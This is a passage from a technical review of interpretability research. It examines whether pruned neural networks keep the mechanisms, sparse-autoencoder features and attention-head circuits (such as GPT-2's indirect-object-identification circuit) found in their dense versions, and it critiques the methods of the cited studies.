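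To create networks with different mechanisms, they added a small box to CIFAR-10 images and let its position reveal the correct class. A ResNet-18 trained on these images relied on the box, and its accuracy fell sharply when they placed the box at random. A second ResNet-18, trained without boxes, was unaffected. The researchers found no linear path of low loss between the two networks, even after reordering neurons. They could easily find a curved one, of the form

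(1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two networks, t runs from 0 to 1, and training chooses the intermediate weights θ₁₂ to keep the loss low.

This experiment shows that networks with different mechanisms can lack a linear connection. It does not establish the general claim that networks without a linear connection have different mechanisms. That would require showing that networks with the same mechanisms are always linearly connected once their neurons are in the right order, which is hard because a search for the right order can fail even when one exists. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still describes the claim as a conjecture.

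Lubana and colleagues also define "mechanism" more narrowly than circuit researchers do. Their definition covers which properties of the input matter, not which neurons or attention heads process them. By this definition, the network with two identical units keeps its mechanism after pruning and retraining, although its circuit changes.

Lubana and colleagues also point out that ordinary finetuning usually leaves a network linearly connected to its pretrained version, and so may not remove the network's dependence on a misleading cue. Recovery training after pruning might preserve such a dependence for the same reason, though neither Lubana's group nor Juneja's pruned its networks. Changing the cue in the input and comparing how the dense and pruned networks respond would test this without measuring a barrier.

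## Whether features found in the dense network still describe the pruned one

Linear connectivity compares whole networks, but interpretability researchers usually make narrower claims, such as that a certain direction in a layer represents French text. In language models, they often find such features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). After pruning, they can ask whether the SAE trained on the dense model still works on the pruned one, and whether a new SAE trained on the pruned model would find the same features.

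A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the dense network may still reconstruct the pruned network's activations well, even though an SAE trained on the pruned network would learn different features, because more than one set of features can often describe the same activations.

### A limit on the old SAE's error

Let x be a layer's activations in the dense model, x′ = x + δ the activations that the same input produces after pruning, and f the old SAE. The SAE's error on the dense model is the distance between x and f(x). Gupte and colleagues derive an upper bound on its error after pruning, assuming that the SAE is Lipschitz, which means that for some fixed number L, moving its input by any distance moves its output by at most L times that distance.

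One can get from x′ to f(x′) by going through x and f(x). The direct distance cannot be longer than this detour, so

‖x′ − f(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x′ − x‖ + ‖x − f(x)‖ + ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − f(x)‖ + (1 + L)‖δ‖

Squaring this and averaging over inputs gives

average squared error after pruning ≤ (√E₀ + (1 + L)ε)²

E₀ is the SAE's average squared error on the dense model, and ε² is the average of ‖δ‖², the perturbation energy. If E₀ = 1, L = 1 and ε² = 0.25, the error can rise to at most (1 + 2 × 0.5)² = 4. It could also stay at 1 or fall.

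Perturbation energy depends on the inputs as well as the weights. For one neuron whose weights change by Δwᵢ, it is

ε² = Σᵢⱼ Δwᵢ Δwⱼ E[xᵢxⱼ]

where E[xᵢxⱼ] is the average product of inputs i and j. For a whole layer, one adds up the neurons. When i and j are the same input, the average product is that input's second moment. In the earlier example with weights of 0.3 and 1.0, the inputs' second moments are 100 and 1. Removing the 0.3, as magnitude pruning does, therefore costs 0.3² × 100 = 9, while removing the 1.0 would cost only 1² × 1 = 1.

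Wanda includes the second moments but ignores the products of different inputs. Suppose a neuron has weights of 1 and −1 on two inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The two contributions nearly cancel, so removing both weights changes the neuron's output by a mean squared error of only 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, but Wanda's scores total 2. If both weights were 1, the error would be 3.8, and Wanda's scores would still total 2. SparseGPT takes the correlations into account. The theory therefore suggests that SparseGPT should disturb an old SAE least and magnitude pruning most.

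### Reconstruction holds up better than interventions

Gupte and colleagues tested this on four language models, which they pruned without recovery training. They used existing SAEs without changing them. Most of their results concern Gemma-2-2B, a 2024 model for which the Gemma Scope collection has an SAE at each of the 26 layers.

They used several scores, including explained variance, which is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reconstructs. The KL score measures how well the model's predictions are preserved when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations. It is 1 if the predictions don't change and 0 if they change as much as they would if all the activations were replaced with zeros.

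Two other scores measure the effect of removing features. For spurious correlation removal, researchers train a classifier on activations from biased data, so it learns, for instance, to guess a person's profession from their gender. They then set the gender features to zero and measure how much of the bias disappears. If the biased classifier is 60% accurate on balanced data, an unbiased one is 90% accurate, and removing the gender features raises the biased classifier's accuracy to 75%, the score is 0.5 because half the gap has closed. Targeted probe perturbation uses a separate classifier for each class. If deleting the features for book reviews lowers the book classifier's accuracy by 30 points and the others' by an average of 3, the score is the difference, 0.27.

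The table gives the averages over all layers of Gemma-2-2B at 50% sparsity, with ten features deleted in each intervention.

| Score | Dense | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL score | 0.987 | 0.968 | 0.987 | 0.986 |
| Explained variance | 0.881 | 0.793 | 0.863 | 0.847 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.284 | 0.182 | 0.250 | 0.230 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.045 | 0.013 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

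With Wanda, the KL score did not change and explained variance fell by about 2%, but the two intervention scores fell by 12% and 27%. With magnitude pruning, the intervention scores fell by 36% and 71%. The KL score tends to stay high because it is measured against zeroing a whole layer's activations, which does severe damage. Magnitude pruning lowered the KL score by only 0.019, but this made the gap between the score and 1 two and a half times as large.

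An SAE can also keep reconstructing activations accurately after a feature changes its meaning. If the pruned model began to use its "French" direction for German text too, the SAE would reconstruct the activations as accurately as before, but the label "French" would be wrong.

The intervention scores also have limits. Targeted probe perturbation was low even in the dense model, so the 27% drop with Wanda amounts to about one percentage point of accuracy. Both scores measure changes in the classifiers that the researchers trained on the activations, rather than changes in the language model's own answers. They show that deleting the old features affects those classifiers less after pruning, but not that the model has stopped using the features.

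Results varied across the other three models. Gemma-2-9B followed the same pattern, with mostly smaller losses. In Pythia-70M, by far the smallest, the spurious correlation removal score fell from 0.073 to 0.015 with Wanda and to 0.005 with magnitude pruning. In Mistral-7B, that score didn't fall with magnitude pruning or Wanda and barely changed with SparseGPT, but the targeted probe perturbation score fell from 0.050 to 0.021 with magnitude pruning. Mistral-7B had SAEs for only three layers, so its averages are less reliable.

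These models may not have kept their performance. Gupte and colleagues report that at 50% sparsity, Gemma-2-2B had a perplexity of 212 with Wanda and 141 with SparseGPT. A perplexity of 212 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 212 equally likely tokens. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) also pruned Gemma-2-2B to 50% sparsity with Wanda in an earlier study, *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*. They report a loss of 3.125, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 23. The two Wanda results are so far apart that the test texts or settings probably differed. Neither study gives a figure for the dense model, so we can't tell how much performance the model lost.

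### Where the theory does not fit

The derivation needs a Lipschitz SAE, and Gupte and colleagues name ReLU and GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU, as functions that meet this condition. But the Gemma Scope SAEs use a different function, JumpReLU:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

Training sets a separate threshold θ for each feature. If θ is 1, raising z from 0.99 to 1.01 raises the output from 0 to 1.01. The output changes about 50 times as much as the input, and this ratio grows without limit as the two inputs approach the threshold from either side. No fixed L can bound this ratio, so the bound does not apply to the SAEs in the main experiment.

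One could repair it by adding a term for features that cross their thresholds. The extra error would be small if pruning pushed few features across, but perturbation energy alone does not determine how many cross.

The measurements support part of the theory. Magnitude pruning produced roughly twice the perturbation energy of the other two methods and usually did the most damage. Gupte and colleagues' results contain exceptions to this ordering, although they claim it holds at every layer and for every score. At layer 22, for example, spurious correlation removal was higher after magnitude pruning (0.442) than in the dense model (0.404) or after Wanda (0.385).

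The theory is less accurate at distinguishing Wanda from SparseGPT. SparseGPT had lower perturbation energy in the early, middle and late layers of Gemma-2-2B, yet Wanda preserved explained variance and spurious correlation removal better in all three groups. This is consistent with an upper bound, because the method with the lower bound can still have the larger error. But perturbation energy alone does not determine how well an SAE trained on the dense network works after pruning.

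The differences between layers are also hard to explain with the theory. The table gives the perturbation energy for Gemma-2-2B at 50% sparsity and the percentage drop in spurious correlation removal.

| Layers | Energy, magnitude | Energy, Wanda | Fall in score, magnitude (%) | Fall in score, Wanda (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (0–8) | 57.4 | 31.9 | 34 | 13 |
| Middle (9–17) | 47.1 | 21.2 | 57 | 21 |
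| Late (18–25) | 53.7 | 26.5 | 18 | 4 |

The middle layers had the lowest energy but lost the most. Gupte and colleagues suggest that damage from the early layers accumulates. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and these SAEs take that total as input. The δ in the bound should therefore include the changes from all earlier layers, but the energies in the table include only each layer's own changes.

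Changes carried over from earlier layers explain why a middle layer can degrade more than its own energy suggests, but not why the late layers degrade less, since even more layers precede them. Gupte and colleagues propose that late layers depend less on earlier ones, but acknowledge that their theory does not account for the pattern. The pattern also depends on the score. With magnitude pruning, explained variance fell more in the late layers (13%) than in the middle ones (11%).

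They used the finding to prune less in the early layers, starting at 20% sparsity and rising to 60% from the middle of the model onwards. At the same average sparsity, perplexity fell from 212 to 148 with Wanda and from 141 to 98 with SparseGPT. This shows that protecting the early layers helps preserve the model's predictions. They did not test whether the old SAEs also worked better.

### Comparing the old SAE with a new one

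If the pruned model's activations are harder to describe, an old SAE that works somewhat worse on them may still be the best available. Gupte and colleagues tested this in their 2025 study by training new SAEs on the activations of the pruned GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. The table compares the old and new SAEs on the residual stream at layer 12 of the pruned Gemma-2-2B.

| | Old SAE | New SAE |
|---|---|---|
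| Explained variance | 0.867 | 0.883 |
| KL score | 0.989 | 0.978 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.243 | 0.047 |
| Features active per token | 82 | 4,659 |

They concluded that one can keep the old SAE instead of training another. The last row weakens this conclusion, because the new SAE used 57 times as many features per token as the old one and so was hardly sparse. With thousands of active features, an SAE can spread one property over many of them, so deleting ten removes little of it. The new SAE's low intervention score may therefore be due to how it was trained and not to the pruned model. A fair comparison would need a new SAE about as sparse as the old one.

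The results for the layer's feedforward part are even harder to use. The model's loss without an SAE is 5.056 in the old SAE's results and 3.125 in the new one's, so the researchers apparently did not test the two SAEs under the same conditions.

They also pruned the old SAE. Removing 25% of its weights left explained variance at 0.867 and spurious correlation removal at 0.245. This suggests that the SAE does not need all its weights, but it does not show whether its features still mean the same thing in the pruned model.

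An SAE trained on the dense model can still reconstruct the pruned model's activations well when pruning has destroyed almost all of the model's performance. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó applied a published SAE for Gemma 3 1B, a model with about a billion weights, to pruned copies of that model. After pruning with Wanda to 50% sparsity, the share of variance that the SAE failed to reconstruct rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%, and they recommend continuing to use existing SAEs up to that level. But the model's perplexity had risen from 64.2 to 34,020, so it could no longer predict text.

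A possible reason is that a few very large activations make up most of the variance, as in the earlier example where they kept CKA high. An SAE that reconstructs those few would score well whatever happened to the rest. Borobia and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### How many features a new SAE finds again

Borobia and colleagues also trained new SAEs on a middle layer of the dense and pruned versions of three models. They pruned the models without recovery training. They counted a feature from the dense model as surviving if it and a feature from the pruned model were each other's closest match and the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees or less.

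They then sorted the dense model's features into five equal groups by how often they were active. The table gives the survival rates in percent, with each model's perplexity before and after pruning.

| Model and pruning | Perplexity | All features | Rarest fifth | Most frequent fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude 30% | 64.2 → 333 | 52.1 | 76.0 | 14.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda 30% | 64.2 → 822 | 66.9 | 85.2 | 35.1 |
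| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda 50% | 64.2 → 34,020 | 30.6 | 65.2 | 0.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, magnitude 30% | 410 → 2,359 | 21.3 | 26.5 | 13.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Wanda 30% | 410 → 489 | 79.4 | 86.7 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda 30% | 17.7 → 20.9 | – | 95.7 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda 50% | 17.7 → 53.1 | 71.1 | 91.3 | 22.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, magnitude 50% | 17.7 → 2,583 | 51.1 | 77.2 | 1.5 |

Only Llama pruned with Wanda to 30% sparsity came reasonably close to keeping its performance, and its perplexity still rose by 18%. Gemma 2's perplexity rose by a similar proportion under the same pruning, but the dense model's perplexity of 410 is implausibly high. Borobia and colleagues suspect that their short test passages are the cause. The mildest pruning of Gemma 3, by magnitude to 20% sparsity, raised perplexity from 64.2 to 93.8. Pruning damaged the models in the other rows.

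Borobia and colleagues write that Wanda consistently did better than magnitude pruning at the same sparsity, but their perplexities for Gemma 3 contradict this. Wanda was worse at 20% sparsity (286 against 93.8), at 30% and at 40% (9,315 against 4,472). At 20% and 30%, the copy pruned with Wanda kept more of the dense model's features even though it predicted text less well.

### SAEs that started from the same random weights

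The survival rates are surprisingly high, given that at most 3.9% of features matched when Borobia and colleagues trained SAEs on the same model with different seeds. They argue that the gap must reflect what pruning preserves. However, they used seed 0 for all comparisons between dense and pruned models, so those SAEs had the advantage of shared starting weights, which the SAEs trained with different seeds lacked.

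A shared start can produce matches by itself. Suppose that a feature begins with the same direction in both SAEs, with length 1, and that training adds a change of length a in each. Even if the two changes have nothing in common and are at right angles to each other and to the starting direction, the cosine between the final directions is

1 / (1 + a²)

This cosine stays above 0.7 while a is below about 0.65, so a feature that training moved only moderately will count as surviving, whatever pruning did to the model. With different seeds, the two starting directions would be almost at right angles, and the same changes would give a cosine near zero.

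The pruned Llama with a perplexity of 2,583 fits this explanation. It had largely stopped working, yet about half of its features supposedly survived. Two SAEs trained on the intact Llama with different seeds shared only 2.3% of their features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) describe the same problem in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They report that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, and suspect that this helped an earlier study find matching features in neighbouring layers.

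They also show that agreement between seeds can be higher than 1–4%. They trained SAEs on 8 billion tokens and counted two features as shared if both their encoder and decoder weights matched with a cosine of at least 0.7. In an SAE with about 32,000 features trained on Pythia-160M, 42% of the features also appeared with a second seed. The share was 30% for an SAE with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. Agreement rose with longer training and fell as SAEs grew larger.

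Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared with another seed about 75% of the time on average. They counted a feature as reappearing if any feature in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it, which is more lenient than requiring a mutual match.

Borobia and colleagues trained their SAEs on only 1.5 million distinct tokens, repeated many times. The low agreement between seeds may therefore mean that many features stayed close to their random starting directions. A shared seed would inflate feature survival most in that case.

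The survival rates can still indicate which pruned models differ more from the dense one, because the seed was the same for every level of pruning, but they cannot indicate what share of the features pruning preserved. In Gemma 3, survival under magnitude pruning fell from 73% at 20% sparsity to 1% at 60%, a decline that the shared seed cannot explain.

### Why rare features seem to survive

Borobia and colleagues consider the survival of rare features their most striking result. When features were grouped into fifths by frequency, survival fell from each fifth to the next, from rarest to most frequent, in 11 of 17 conditions. They suggest that frequent features depend on weights that many features share, while rare ones use more specialised weights that pruning is less likely to disturb.

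A shared seed could be a simpler explanation. Training adjusts an SAE feature mainly on the inputs that activate it, so a rare feature gets fewer adjustments and may stay closer to its starting direction. Two SAEs with the same seed would then agree best on their rarest features, even if they had learned little about them.

Studies that vary the seed find the opposite pattern, with rare features harder to reproduce. Paulo and Belrose found that the features that fired least often were those no other SAE shared, although many unshared features fired frequently. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features, which reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for unstable features, which reappeared in at most 5%. If rare features are the hardest to reproduce across seeds but the easiest to match when the seed is the same,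 the seed probably accounts for much of the effect.

Nobody has repeated the comparison between dense and pruned models with different seeds, which would settle the question. Until someone does, there is no good reason to expect a rare feature, such as one related to safety, to survive pruning better than a common one.

### Does survival predict a feature's effect?

Borobia and colleagues also tested whether the surviving features mattered more to the model's output. They took the 100 features that matched best between the dense and pruned SAEs and the 100 that matched worst. For each feature, they replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, with that feature left out, and measured the KL divergence from the model's original predictions.

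The best-matched and worst-matched features had almost the same effect. In the dense Gemma 3, the average divergence was 0.695 for the best-matched and 0.696 for the worst-matched. The difference was at most 1.2% in the three dense models and their copies pruned with Wanda to 30% sparsity. Borobia and colleagues conclude that whether a feature survives pruning does not predict its causal importance.

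But the divergence also includes the effect of the SAE's reconstruction error, which is the same whichever feature is left out. In the dense Gemma 3, their SAE failed to reconstruct 37% of the variance. Suppose the reconstruction alone causes a divergence of 0.690, and leaving out one feature adds 0.005 while leaving out another adds 0.001. The totals are 0.695 and 0.691, which differ by less than 1% even though the first feature matters five times as much. Subtracting the divergence that the full reconstruction causes would have removed this problem. Their result therefore does not settle whether surviving features matter more.

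Gerasimov and colleagues compared features that were stable across seeds with features that were not, by setting them to zero in the reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model predicted the next token. Deleting stable features did much more damage, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable ones to compensate for their being active less often. This shows that whether a feature has a match can be related to its effect on the model's predictions, when the experiment can detect such effects. They did not prune the model, so the result does not show that features that survive pruning are more important.

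### When features fail to match one by one

Even with different seeds and well-trained SAEs, a missing match would not prove that pruning removed the information. Suppose that the dense model's SAE has three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and that the pruned model's SAE uses these directions instead:

(2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3

The new directions are also at right angles to one another and span the same space as the old ones. But the highest cosine between an old and a new direction is 2/3, so no features would match at a threshold of 0.7. Survival would therefore be zero, even though each old direction is an exact linear combination of the new ones.

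SAEs trained with different seeds show a similar pattern. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of these SAEs mostly lay in the same lower-dimensional part of the activation space, even though the individual directions differed. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes that SAEs can function alike without reproducing each other's features.

A better way to test what pruning changes would be to train several SAEs with different seeds on each model. One could then compare how often features match between two SAEs trained on the dense model with how often they match between one trained on the dense model and one trained on the pruned model. If the first rate were 75% and the second 60%, differences between seeds would not explain the 15-point gap. One would also need to compare the spaces that the unmatched features cover, or use a crosscoder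 to train a single set of features on both models at once. This test would be especially informative on a pruned model that has regained its accuracy, since the studies so far pruned without recovery training.

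## Whether the same components still do the work

A pruned network could keep a feature such as "this name has already occurred" but compute it with different attention heads. To check for this, researchers need a behaviour whose components they already know. They usually choose indirect object identification, in which a known GPT-2 circuit completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object of "gave".

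### Measuring what a head contributes

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The logit difference is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John", so it is positive when the right name scores higher. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, measured an average difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 over 100,000 sentences of this kind. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. GPT-2 gave the right name the higher score in 99.3% of cases.

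Activation patching tests how much of this logit difference depends on one head. Researchers replace the head's activation with its activation on a corrupted sentence, such as one where Paul gives the drink instead of John. If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 2.0, then 1.5 of it depended on information the head carried, whether the head affected the output directly or through later heads.

Direct logit attribution splits the logit difference into one contribution per component without changing the model. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, and the logits depend almost linearly on the final total. Let h_c be the output of component c at the last position, and let u_Mary and u_John be the output weights for the two names. Then

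logit difference ≈ Σ h_c · (u_Mary − u_John)

The sum has a term for each attention head, each feedforward layer and the input. It is approximate because the model rescales the total before computing the logits. A head with a term of +2 pushes directly towards "Mary", but a head that only influences other heads may have a term near zero even if it is important.

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find such heads. This method replaces a head's output only in the input to certain later components. They worked backwards from the logits, first finding the heads that affect them directly and then the heads that those depend on.

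### How GPT-2 finds the right name

The circuit finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. Its 26 heads, out of GPT-2's 144, fall into seven groups. The contributions in the table come from Faumi and Sumanathilaka, who used 300 sentences with an average logit difference of 2.942.

| Heads | What they do | Direct contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | Detect that the second "John" repeats an earlier name | −0.037 |
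| Previous token | Pass information about the first "John" to the next word | −0.045 |
| Induction | Use that information to detect the repetition by another route | −0.085 |
| S-inhibition | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" | 0.384 |
| Name mover | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output | 3.576 |
| Negative name mover | Attend to a name and lower its score | −2.094 |
| Backup name mover | Copy the name when the name movers fail | 0.427 |

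The heads that detect the repetition contribute almost nothing directly to the output, because they work through the S-inhibition heads, which work mainly by changing where the name movers attend. The name movers copy whatever name they attend to. In the intact model, they direct 59% of their attention to the right name on average, but they depend on other heads to find it.

The negative name movers lower the score of the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

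Backup name movers contribute little until the name movers are ablated, when the backups start copying the name instead. Suppose a name mover contributes 3 to the logit difference and a backup head contributes 0. If ablating the name mover raises the backup's contribution to 2, the logit difference falls by only 1, and that drop understates the name mover's contribution in the intact model. If pruning removed only the name mover, the model would still give "Mary" the higher logit, even without recovery training, but a different head would be copying the name.

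The 26 heads do not fully explain the behaviour. The circuit failed the hardest of Wang and colleagues' own tests, and they did not trace what the feedforward layers do. GPT-2 can't do the task without the feedforward layers after the first, so pruning neurons can disrupt the behaviour even if every head in the circuit remains.

### Removed heads and misdirected heads

Faumi and Sumanathilaka made 12 pruned versions of GPT-2 without retraining them. They removed either whole attention heads or feedforward neurons, choosing those with the smallest weights or choosing at random, at 30%, 50% or 70% sparsity. The table shows some of the results, with the name movers' direct contribution as a percentage of its value in the intact model.

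| What they removed | Accuracy (%) | Logit difference | Name movers (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8 | 2.942 | 100 | 11.5 |
| Smallest heads, 30% | 51.4 | 0.200 | 9.2 | 23.4 |
| Smallest heads, 50% | 45.7 | −0.199 | 0 | 41.2 |
| Random heads, 30% | 36.4 | −0.706 | −8.9 | 140.1 |
| Smallest neurons, 30% | 17.7 | −2.475 | −30.8 | 74.6 |
| Random neurons, 30% | 35.6 | −0.896 | −8.5 | 102.1 |
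| Smallest neurons, 70% | 42.2 | −0.692 | −4.4 | 18,934 |

Pruning the half of the heads with the smallest weights removed the name movers, negative name movers and backup name movers at the end of the circuit. The backup heads could not take over because they were gone too, and accuracy was close to the 50% that guessing between the two names would give.

Removing 30% of the neurons, by contrast, made the model choose the right name in only 17.7% of sentences, far less often than it would by guessing, even though all 26 heads kept their weights. On average, the model made the wrong name about 12 times as likely as the right one. The two strongest name movers still copied names, but they now directed 60% and 65% of their attention to "John" and only 12% and 5% to "Mary". The name movers' total contribution fell from 3.576 to −1.102.

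The negative name movers' contribution also changed sign, from −2.094 to about +0.48. A positive contribution favours the correct name, though Faumi and Sumanathilaka count the change as further harm. The sign change is consistent with the change in attention, since a head that lowers the score of whichever name it attends to will help "Mary" if it attends to "John".

These misdirected heads account for less than half of the model's preference for the wrong name. The S-inhibition heads and the three kinds of name mover together contributed about −1.05 to the logit difference of −2.475, and the rest came from other parts of the model.

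Faumi and Sumanathilaka's explanation for the misdirected attention contradicts their method. They write that magnitude pruning removed the largest neurons, which carry the name and position information the heads need, but they actually removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights. It might matter that they chose the smallest neurons across the whole model, which could have removed a larger share of some layers than others, whereas random pruning took the same share from every layer. They did not test whether this difference mattered.

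The neuron-pruned model shows that two common checks can miss serious damage. Someone counting the surviving heads would think the circuit was intact. By perplexity, the model would also look less damaged than the one that lost 30% of its heads at random, although it was only half as accurate on the task. Testing task accuracy would have revealed the problem, however, and the model's perplexity of 74.6 was already more than six times the original.

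Accuracy fell to about half or below in every version, so the study does not show that a circuit can reorganise while the network keeps its accuracy. It also used a single random seed, so each random condition was drawn only once, and small differences between the rows may be due to chance.

Which components matter most depends on the behaviour. Faumi and Sumanathilaka repeated the test with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1743 to the year 17", which GPT-2 should complete with a number above 43. The feedforward layers contribute most to this task. Removing the smallest 30% of neurons lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 0.2%, while removing the smallest 30% of heads lowered it to 66.1%. After head pruning, patching one of the surviving heads had a larger effect than before. They take this as a sign that the head was compensating for the removed ones, much as the backup heads did,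 but here too the model had lost much of its accuracy.

### Concentrating a behaviour in fewer connections

Reorganisation would be clearest in a network that performs as well as before but relies on heads that used to be secondary. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) comes close to testing for this by pruning the connections that carry one behaviour while training the model to keep that behaviour.

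The method treats a model as a network of connections between components. GPT-2 has 2,041 of them, each running from the output of one head or layer to the input of a later one. After a cut, the later component receives the activation from a corrupted sentence instead of the real one. In each round, the method cuts up to 30% of the remaining connections, starting with those it estimates have the least effect. It then trains a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights, until the output through the remaining connections matches the original model's. It undoes the round's cuts if accuracy on the task falls by more than five points or perplexity on other text rises by more than 5%.

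The training thus resembles recovery by distillation, but the cuts serve to isolate a behaviour, and the finished model still has all its weights and connections. Across four behaviours and eight models, the resulting circuits were smaller than the best ones found in the unmodified models in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The table compares the two kinds of circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2, at about 95% accuracy.

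| | After condensation | In the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 58 | 256 |
| Heads | 24 | 61 |
| Heads with a role in Wang and colleagues' circuit | 17 | 25 |
| KL divergence from the original model's predictions | 0.056 | 0.50 |

The condensed circuit keeps all three name movers and drops three of the eight backup heads, so it does not rely on heads that were secondary in the original. In the typical case across all behaviours and models, every connection in the condensed circuit was also in the unmodified model's circuit, compared with 8% of connections in a random set of the same size.

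However, the method makes backup heads unlikely to take over, because it starts by cutting the connections that matter least in the intact model, where backup heads matter little by definition. Pruning by weight size does not select connections this way, so it could remove a name mover and keep its backup. The condensation results therefore do not rule out a takeover after ordinary pruning.

Senthil Kumar searched the original and condensed models for circuits in the same way, with all their connections open again. For indirect object identification, the circuit in the condensed model was typically 16 times smaller at matched accuracy. Circuits for the other three behaviours were no smaller. Training had therefore made a smaller part of the network sufficient for the chosen behaviour, much as one unit can come to carry the whole signal in the network with two identical units.

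This change required both pruning and training. In the controls, the same training with no connections cut left the estimated importance spread over about as many connections as before, and cutting connections without training gave circuits 7.4 times larger on average.

An intervention on the S-inhibition heads gave a similar result. Senthil Kumar changed the signal these heads send to the name movers so that it pointed to the other name. The answer switched as predicted in 64.5% of cases in the unmodified GPT-2 and in 93.0% in the condensed circuit. Cutting the other connections around the unmodified model's own circuit, without any training, raised the rate to 73.5%, so some of the increase comes from removing other routes rather than from changes in the weights. Senthil Kumar notes that the circuits' different sizes may also matter.

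The circuits gave the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test examples. With all connections open, the condensed models had a median perplexity 9% higher than the original model on Wikipedia text. Training changed the weights, so overlap between the circuits cannot show that the shared connections carry the same information as before.

### Several circuits in one unpruned model

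A search may find a different circuit after pruning even if the network has not changed, because one network can contain many circuits that perform the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for such alternatives in GPT-2 without changing its weights.

The researchers used a search that learns which connections to keep and sets the rest to zero. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its connections. For indirect object identification, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of about 32,500 in their finer division of the model. Both gave the right name every time, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both. For eight other tasks, the overlap was between 5.1% and 11.0%.

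Two random selections of the same sizes as the first pair of circuits would share about 46 connections. The real circuits shared about twice as many, though Chen and colleagues describe these overlaps as close to chance. Eleven connections appeared in all 20 circuits for the task, whereas 20 random selections of 3% of the connections would almost never all share even one. Those 11 connections alone gave more than 90% accuracy.

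Three of the connections were enough for 86.7%. They lead from the input through the first feedforward layer to a single head, and then to the output. When Chen and colleagues barred the search from using these three, it could no longer find a good circuit for the whole task. It still found good ones when they split the sentences into those that name Mary first and those that name John first. They conclude that no connection is indispensable, but their results suggest that the search for a circuit covering both kinds of sentence depends on a small set of shared connections.

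The three-connection circuit can do the task, but the intact model uses the circuit's head differently. The head is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers. In the intact model, it mostly attends to the right name and lowers its score. In isolation, it picks the right name, probably because it receives no information about where to attend and so attends equally to every word. It would then lower the score of "John" twice, because "John" occurs twice, and the score of "Mary" only once, leaving "Mary" with the higher score.

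This weakens Chen and colleagues' claim that the alternative circuits, unlike backup heads, are all active in normal operation. A circuit that works when everything else is set to zero may do something different when the rest of the network is running. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, warn that replacing activations with zeros or averages can lead a search to compensating components or even to a newly learned solution. They use activations from corrupted sentences instead.

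Ablating the rest of a network can also make a known circuit perform better than the full model. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested Wang and colleagues' circuit on sentences that also repeat the right name, for example by adding "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink. Both names occur twice, so a rule that discards repeated names should fail. The full model had a logit difference of 2.118, and the circuit alone had 2.722. When "Mary" occurred three times, the figures were 1.227 and 3.174.

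The isolated circuit did better, with near-perfect performance, because the test had replaced most of its inputs with averages. The heads that detect repetition could still receive information from the second "John" but not from the repeated "Mary", so they always marked "John" as the name to discard. In the full model, at least one S-inhibition head divided its attention between the two names. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on these sentences, they found all the original heads again, with 92% and 85% overlap in connections. The full model thus seems to use the same heads with additional inputs.

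### Telling a changed network from a changed search

The result of a circuit search depends on the method and its settings. Haider and colleagues compared several methods on indirect object identification in GPT-2. Three found circuits with 93% to 96% accuracy, but those circuits contained about 82, 59 and 34 of the model's 144 heads.

Small changes to a single method can also change which circuit it finds. Chen and colleagues found that one search method gives different circuits when it goes through the heads within each layer in a different order, and a second does so when the sentences contain different names. With a third method, the two least similar circuits from repeated runs shared 34% of their connections when the circuits had to match the model's full output probabilities, but only 6.4% when they just had to get the task right. In both cases, the circuits were about 97% accurate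 or better.

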